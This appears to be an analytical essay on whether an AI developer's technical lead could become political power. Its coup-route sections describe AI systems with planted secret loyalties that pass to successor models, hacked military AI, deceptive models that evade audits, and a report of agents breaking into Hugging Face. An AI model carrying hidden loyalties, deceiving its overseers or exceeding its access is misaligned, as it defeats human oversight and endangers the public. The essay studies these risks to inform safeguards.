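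Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements from all over the economy. One project could pull ahead only if it improved itself faster than the rest of the world combined could improve its technology. Companies also trade and copy, so each benefits from what the others discover. Past changes in the pace of growth, such as the Industrial Revolution, spread across many firms and countries.

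Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds a transformative AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that already has large effects. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. On this view, by the time anyone has superintelligence, many others will have AI that is nearly as good, and governments will have had years of warning. Kokotajlo reports that people often cite Christiano to argue that no single project will dominate, because coalitions of slightly weaker projects would counterbalance the leader.

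In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventions change the world only as fast as organisations learn to use them, which has usually taken decades. They add that many skills depend on feedback from real use, which a company can't speed up by doing more research. A developer could therefore have a model years ahead of its rivals and still have to wait for hospitals, banks and armies to adopt it.

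The closeness of the current race supports the diffusion side. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts four companies within 25 points of each other on a chess-style rating of which answers people prefer. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026 means that people would choose the leader's answer about 53% of the time. But people still did most of the research when these ratings were made. If the first company to automate its research speeds up before the others, the race may not stay close.

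Hanson's argument depends on whether useful improvements come from everywhere or mainly from AI research inside a few companies. If AI can do most of the innovating itself, the comparison with "the rest of the world" is less reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about uses that need other people's cooperation, but a company could look for flaws in other people's software without waiting for customers. Both sides may also be right about different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could speed up first on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and remain slow on messier ones.

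### Deterrence by sabotage

States could attack even a private developer with a large lead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

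Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and everyone could suffer if it lost control. The threatened state could respond by spying on the project, corrupting its training runs, launching cyberattacks on its power supply and, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Since every major power can expect such a response, none has much to gain from trying to get far ahead. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

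If they are right, a company could not dominate the world without a state to protect it, and the state that did so would risk an attack. But deterrence requires rivals to notice the attempt in time. Nuclear powers can count each other's missiles, but a software explosion could happen in existing buildings, where rivals might not notice it. A rival that discovers the acceleration after four months may be too late. Eth and Davidson make the related point that regulations based on computing power would quickly become outdated if software improved that fast.

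Companies already use AI in their research, and it is unclear when that becomes a bid for superintelligence. A cautious state might attack too early and start a war over an ordinary training run. Sabotage might delay the leader by only weeks, especially if the leader had copies of its models elsewhere. The threat of sabotage comes from foreign states, so it would do little to stop a company from gaining power over its own country with its government's support.

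### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic has published more than any other developer about how far AI has taken over its research. In September 2026 it estimated, using ratings made by Claude models, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

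The two findings are compatible. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, the whole would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. This example is rough, because AI also helps people with work it doesn't lead, and a quarter of the projects may not take a quarter of the time.

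By the same law, the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of the speed of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different shares in their headlines, but both report that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the time people need to check it would limit the pace.

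Some tests give better evidence of progress on research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test in which AI systems rerun the analysis behind a published paper. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores 15 months later. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a comparison of research decisions from the same Anthropic work, in which Claude models released in 2025 beat the company's human researchers half the time and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, though this measures use rather than progress.

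Cunningham, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and his colleagues try to determine whether all this is enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress would then keep speeding up without any more researchers or chips. They point out that full automation would not guarantee it, because ideas could still get harder to find. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

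$$\underbrace{\text{return to research}}_{\approx 1} \times \underbrace{\text{gain in research effort from better AI}}_{x} \times \underbrace{\text{gain in capability from better algorithms}}_{\approx 6.5} > 1$$

The return to research is $\lambda/\beta$ in the earlier notation. Its estimated value is 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from the relationship between computing power and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The unknown $x$ therefore has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

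To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$), whereas 15% per point would have produced about a ninefold gain.

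They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only people's work, and research depends on chips and experiments too. Both points suggest that the true value is below 9%. But 9% is an average, and the benefit per point seems to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also list a 2026 estimate of ten times. If only that figure changes, the return to research rises to about 2.1 ($\ln 10 / \ln 3$) and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. A faster increase in research effort would raise the threshold again. The conclusion that AI is not yet sustaining its own acceleration therefore depends on a few numbers that outsiders can estimate only roughly.

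Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, often from employees' impressions. In a randomised experiment by METR in 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. Companies have a reason to report rapid automation if they want investment, or to play it down if they fear regulation. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

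### What a pause does to a lead

If a company is four months ahead and pauses alone for two weeks, its lead shrinks to three and a half months. At today's pace, with the measure doubling every four months, the company's level would fall only from 2 times its rival's to about 1.8 times. If AI research were already doubling the measure every month, it would fall from 16 times to about 11 times. A company therefore loses more by pausing when progress is faster, so voluntary pauses are least attractive when they may be most useful.

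The pauses in AI training in 2026 were short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company halted some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI still had the highest-scoring model in September, but it had built that model before the halt. It announced a broader pause later that month. Nobody has published a measurement of how these pauses affected its lead. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training that summer, so not all of OpenAI's rivals were training at full speed.

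In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable worldwide mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, The Next Web reports. Amodei made a similar appeal in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with its aim. The effect on a developer's lead would depend on the terms of the agreement. If every company stopped and restarted at the same time, their ranking would stay the same, but a limit on capability would let companies below it keep working and catch up.

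A speed limit would be the most direct way to prevent a runaway lead. In the earlier table, barring anyone from doubling faster than every four months would keep the gap at 2 instead of letting it grow to 16. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies promise not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent rate of software progress, without strict security and outside oversight. They also want companies to disclose their rate of progress to trusted third parties, since rivals who can't see each other's research have little reason to slow down.

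An agreement that covered only chips would leave software improvements unrestricted. Eth and Davidson calculate that software alone could improve about thirtyfold in a year even if progress is gradually slowing, with $r$ at 0.7 and a first doubling in one month. A company could therefore comply with a ban on new data centres and still pull ahead using the ones it already had.

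## How a technical lead could become political power

Having the best AI does not give a company power over anyone. In 2026 Anthropic's customers temporarily lost access to Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models. According to the notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for some American organisations after the US government approved this and lifted export controls. Anthropic apparently needed permission to sell its own model. To rule anyone, a developer would have to turn its lead into something that makes people comply, such as money, legal authority, force or consent.

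AI companies and investors already spend money to influence the rules they work under, with mixed results in the 2026 midterms. No developer has come close to ruling a country. The main arguments that one could rule a country depend on AI that can replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation every ruler now needs, and nobody has built such AI yet.

### Influence over rules and rule itself

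A company that lobbies is asking legislators to make a decision. They can take its money and still vote the other way, and voters can replace them. A company would rule only if it could make decisions that others had to obey and nobody could remove it from power. If a parliament refuses a lobbyist's request, he has to try again later, whereas a ruler can dissolve the parliament.

Influence can still make it easier for a developer to take power later. A developer that persuades legislators not to require outside inspections has made any later abuse harder to discover, even though it has broken no law and gained no authority.

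### Company money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of political groups, both with money from the AI industry, fought over AI regulation in the midterms. They worked largely through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

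| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Backers include | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate looks impressive, but it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. The number of wins to expect without its help is the sum of each candidate's chance of winning anyway:

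$$\text{expected wins} = \sum_i p_i$$

Suppose that, without any help, 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 40% chance. On average, they would have won 40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 41.2 seats. These chances are invented, but 41 wins could have happened even if the money changed nothing.

The network's best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, less than the $15 million Public First spent supporting him. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the result that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

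Both networks largely stayed out of the general election. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to a count by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). One exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. A group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there on the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

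Elon Musk spent far more than either network, over $445 million by NDTV Profit's count. Miller and colleagues report that about $224 million of his money went to Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. He also had X and xAI, so he was better placed than anyone to combine money, feed ranking and a chatbot to win an election, and his side lost. His efforts may still have helped, since the Republicans might have lost by more without him, but the result shows that those advantages can't reliably overcome an unpopular cause or a bad year.

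AI had become unpopular by then. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Candidates backed by the industry could also go against its wishes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

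The industry may find it easier to block laws than to win elections. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block a bill that the public wants. Opponents of AI regulation need far fewer allies than its supporters do, and they benefit from every year without a new law.

Cost is unlikely to limit this spending. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. That $40 million is about 0.25% of the revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter. A developer several times richer could spend several times as much on every race in the country, though voters might hold the money against the candidates it helped.

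### When a government depends on one supplier

A developer would have more leverage over a government that could not function without its models. It could ask for favourable laws, high prices or exemption from inspection, and ministers would have to consider what would stop working if they refused. Most companies with large public contracts have some leverage of this kind, but a supplier that also advised the officials deciding whether to replace it would be new.

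Governments can resist a developer's power by seizing the company, cancelling its contracts or forbidding its exports. They can also keep several suppliers, which is realistic while the leading models are so similar. If one developer pulled far ahead, choosing a rival would mean accepting much worse AI, which could be hard to justify during a war.

The government that buys the best AI might also be unable to check it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a company with a large lead could become the main source of AI for designing weapons and the only organisation with the skill to inspect that AI. Some Americans, including a congressional commission, have called for a single national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. That could reduce racing and improve security against foreign spies, but every government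 department would then rely on the same source of AI and be exposed to its hidden faults at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore oppose centralisation unless other risks make it necessary.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

Forethought also gives the fullest account of how a small group could go from influence to rule. It starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI that outperformed the best human experts and could control robots would let a leader do without these people.

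The most visible danger is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey one person. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems and already have the authority to ask for them. A company might train AI systems that do engineering work to follow any legal instruction because further restrictions would slow them down. An army in a hurry might buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding what they should do when the two conflict.

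An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. It would do its official job well until that person or group needed it. Forethought considers senior people at AI companies the most likely to plant one. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a loyalty planted in one generation could pass to the next and eventually reach a government or army that had never dealt with the person who planted it.

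Researchers have trained models to deceive users about their aims, but this is not a practical threat today. The deception is basic and easy to discover, and training it into a leading model would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Both obstacles could shrink if AI did this work. Detection should improve too, and nobody knows whether it will improve faster than deception. Auditors would be at a disadvantage if the company they inspected had much better AI.

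The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people can use AI for weapons design, hacking, strategy or persuasion that nobody else can match. Companies already use new models internally months before releasing them, and they may never release the most dangerous abilities. As AI replaces a company's researchers, the group with full access could shrink to a few executives. Power can therefore concentrate in a company's leaders even if the company has several strong competitors, though Forethought expects the risk to be much higher with only one leading project.

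Replacing people also makes a plot easier to hide. If a plan stays secret only when all $n$ people who know about it keep quiet, and each does so with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{secret}) = q^{n}$$

If $q$ is 98%, a plan known to 100 people has a 13% chance of staying secret, and one known to five people has a 90% chance. The formula assumes that each person decides independently, which real plotters don't, but it shows how much a plotter gains in secrecy by replacing people with machines that don't leak the plan.

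### Six routes and the place of persuasion

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI, and adds two conventional routes that AI could make easier.

| Route | What it requires | Use of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one leader | Widespread autonomous weapons with a flawed chain of command | Only to get the system adopted |
| Military AI is secretly loyal | Widespread autonomous weapons and a loyalty that inspectors missed | None |
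| Someone hacks military AI | Widespread autonomous weapons and a large lead in hacking | None |
| Someone secretly builds an army | AI and robots that can design and make weapons almost without people | None |
| Officers stage a conventional coup | Enough soldiers who join in or stand aside | Convincing other units that the coup has already succeeded |
| An elected leader removes the checks on his power | Control of the government | Winning elections and weakening opposition |

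Public opinion hardly matters on the first four routes, because the plotter doesn't need votes. He may not need most of the army either. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the other units did not intervene.

Persuasion could help an elected leader most. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a head of state takes personal control of the best AI and his party wins landslides through perfectly targeted messages. That goes far beyond anything researchers have measured. In the conversation experiments, most of the effect had faded within a year and personalisation added little. A leader could use AI to prosecute opponents selectively and watch his critics without waiting for persuasion to improve, since governments already have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully.

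In a conventional coup, the plotters need people to believe something for only a few hours. An officer who opposes the coup may still stand aside if he thinks every other unit has joined it. Forethought imagines plotters hacking an AI adviser that most of the armed forces use, so that it tells everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support. This resembles synthetic consensus, but it targets a few thousand officers who already trust the source.

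The likely plotter also depends on the route. Secret loyalties, hacking and a private army are most open to the head of an AI company. A president or general is better placed to set up a command structure for military AI that favours him, and only someone already in office can dismantle the limits on that office from within. If a government took over the technology, a developer's lead could therefore end in a dictatorship run by someone else.

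### Who gets the most dangerous models

The ability to find security flaws in software matters for these routes, and in 2026 two companies had to decide who could use it. In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding such flaws. The company warned that these abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely (quoted on a software developer's blog, Willison 2026). Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members.

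OpenAI faced the same decision with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber ability. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would release the model broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full power.

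These restrictions deny criminals an easy tool, but they also hamper defenders. Leading models refused requests from many security teams, which led OpenAI to offer vetted defenders a more permissive model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes a security specialist as saying that the people responding to the break-in at Hugging Face had been unable to use frontier models. OpenAI has since split its access programme into two tiers, one that lets a wider group use general models for defensive work and one that offers specialised models for finding flaws.

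Limiting access leaves the ability with fewer people, and the companies choose most of them. Partners can use Mythos, but Anthropic keeps control of it, because it decides who qualifies and can presumably end their access. The US government has influence too, as the export controls on Mythos 5 showed. A foreign hospital or power company that wants the same protection has no vote in the decisions of Anthropic or the US government.

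Forethought treats this as a choice between two risks. Terrorists can use a dangerous ability if everyone has access to it, but the risk of a coup is greatest if only one person or company does. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar prefer to give cyber abilities first to those who secure critical systems, under supervision by several parties, and then to spread them more widely. Project Glasswing takes a similar approach to early access. Its supervision would be closer to what they propose if auditors and legislators from more than one party could see how Anthropic itself used the model.

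Finding flaws can also make exclusive access less valuable. Once a partner repairs a flaw, nobody can exploit it, including the company whose model found it. However, the 10,000 figure counts flaws the partners found, not flaws they repaired, and some repairs take years to reach every computer.

Neither model makes a coup by hacking possible now, because that route requires armies that rely on autonomous weapons. Exclusive control was also short-lived in this case. Less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model it considered too dangerous to offer in full. The two companies used different tests, so it isn't clear how closely the models match.

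### Why a takeover may fail

States have armies, courts and control over electricity, and a developer has none of these. Its data centres are large buildings that need power, cooling water and regular deliveries of equipment. A government that felt threatened could send in the police. Rival companies and foreign states would also respond, as the theory of deterrence by sabotage predicts, and a lead of a few months may be too short to build an army before they do.

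This objection works well against a chief executive who openly defies a strong government, but not if the plotter is the head of state, because the army and the courts are among the things he is trying to control. It is also weaker if the company has a large industry of its own. In another Forethought scenario, a company openly builds factories and general-purpose robots, which nobody has reason to treat as an army, and converts them to weapons only when the government tries to break it up. Still, the scenario requires the government to let one company grow that large and the conversion to be fast, and no existing company has such robots.

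Staff can refuse orders, resign or talk to the press. The protests at OpenAI that ended Brockman's second donation are a small example of what employees can do while a company needs them. They can also use this power to support their leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that AI could replace the people whose refusal now matters. An engineer's threat to resign has little force if AI can immediately do her job. This argument holds if AI replaces nearly all of them, but a plot can fail because of the few people who remain. Someone has to maintain the power supply, sign for the chips or guard the building. AI could also make refusal more reliable than it is among people. A system trained to reject illegal orders could not be pressured with the loss of a job or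 pension, and if every copy refused, the plotter couldn't switch to a more obedient one.

Nobody has ever carried out an AI-enabled coup. That is good evidence about the AI of 2026 but much weaker evidence about systems that could replace an army, and Forethought's argument is explicitly about AI far beyond today's. This also makes the argument hard to test, because if nothing happens for ten years, its supporters can reply that the AI wasn't yet good enough. More useful evidence would come from the preconditions, such as how many weapons can act without a soldier's consent, who can give them orders, and how many people inside a developer can use its best models without supervision.

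### Losing bargaining power without a coup

Citizens could lose power even if nobody tried to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. Voting and consumer choice are the visible controls, but a state also needs its people to pay taxes, work in its offices and serve in its army, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and they would lose much of their influence over what the economy produces.

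Governments funded mainly by oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing citizens and can use the oil money to keep elites and soldiers loyal. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly, and it would have a strong reason to listen to those companies. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, but automated forces would carry it out unless someone had designed them not to.

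Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome and a worse one. In the milder one, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they have less and less say, and elections continue while officials rely on AI to draft and interpret the laws. In the worse one, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The process reinforces itself because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against limits. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

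Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts leave out the people who would fight back. He points out that feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. How people interpret AI matters as well as what it does. Just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank, the expectation of powerful AI could set off strikes, bans or conflict before the AI arrives.

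The midterm results support his view. Cities restricted data centres, and candidates won by campaigning against technology companies, although AI had replaced only a small part of the workforce. But these voters still had jobs, paid taxes and could withhold their labour and money. Kulveit and colleagues describe what happens once people have lost that leverage. Both views can be right if people act early enough, and the disagreement is then about whether they would notice in time. A long fall in labour's share of income, or in the share of taxes that workers pay, would be a warning that doesn't depend on forecasts.

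This slow loss wouldn't necessarily favour any one developer, because several competing companies could replace workers just as thoroughly as one could. But it would make it easier for someone to take power later, because strikes and mass protest would no longer do them much harm.

### Safeguards at each step

A plotter first needs AI systems that will help him. Published rules for model behaviour are meant to prevent this by committing a developer to train models that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup or plant secret loyalties in other models. These rules have gaps because the parties in a constitutional crisis disagree about what is legal, and early steps towards a coup may look like ordinary lobbying or security research. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep logs and review patterns of use over time, as well as refusing individual requests. The person in charge of training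 can still change the rules, so they work best if outsiders would notice the change.

Audits are supposed to catch a loyalty that someone has already planted. Auditors would need to see a model's inner workings, its training data and preferably the code and records behind it, because a model with hidden aims may pass any test based on conversation alone. Developers can also make it harder to plant a loyalty by dividing the work among teams and having several people review each change. They can also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody tampered with the model after training, but it can't reveal a loyalty planted during training.

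Shared access prevents a small group from having abilities that nobody else can match. Forethought proposes sharing most strategic abilities with the public and keeping weapons research under the supervision of several government bodies. Employees and auditors should have the AI that does AI research, since they need comparable tools to find what an executive might hide. This only works if they get the same model as the executives at about the same time, because a version six months old could be of little use during rapid progress.

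For armies, Forethought recommends AI from several suppliers and a chain of command in which no single person controls enough weapons for a coup. Whether more suppliers help depends on how much force a coup needs. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being secretly disloyal. If a plotter needs two of three suppliers' weapons, his chance is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

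With a single supplier, his chance would be 5%. But if one supplier's share of the weapons is enough, as a few battalions sometimes were when other units stood aside, three suppliers give him three chances, or about 14% in total. The other two suppliers' weapons must therefore be ready to resist. The suppliers must also be separate, because if all three build on one developer's model, a single hidden loyalty could reach all of them.

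Outsiders learn about a company's internal models late or not at all, and embedded evaluators address this weakness. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are there every day could notice things an annual inspection might miss, such as an unexplained training run or an executive with unmonitored access. They need the right to see the most advanced internal models and to report to someone other than the chief executive. A company could end a voluntary arrangement at any time, but expelling the evaluators would itself alert governments and rivals.

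The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, combines several of these ideas. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. The accord is voluntary, and the president described the approach as self-policing. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and the companies will develop the standards together.

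The accord is also aimed mostly at other dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that break into computer systems. An auditor who looked only for these could approve a model that was secretly loyal to the chief executive. The board committee might be the most useful safeguard against misuse by a company's own leaders, provided that the chief executive can't replace its members and that they can see who uses the internal models and for what. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, and could recommend turning some of the accord's promises into law.
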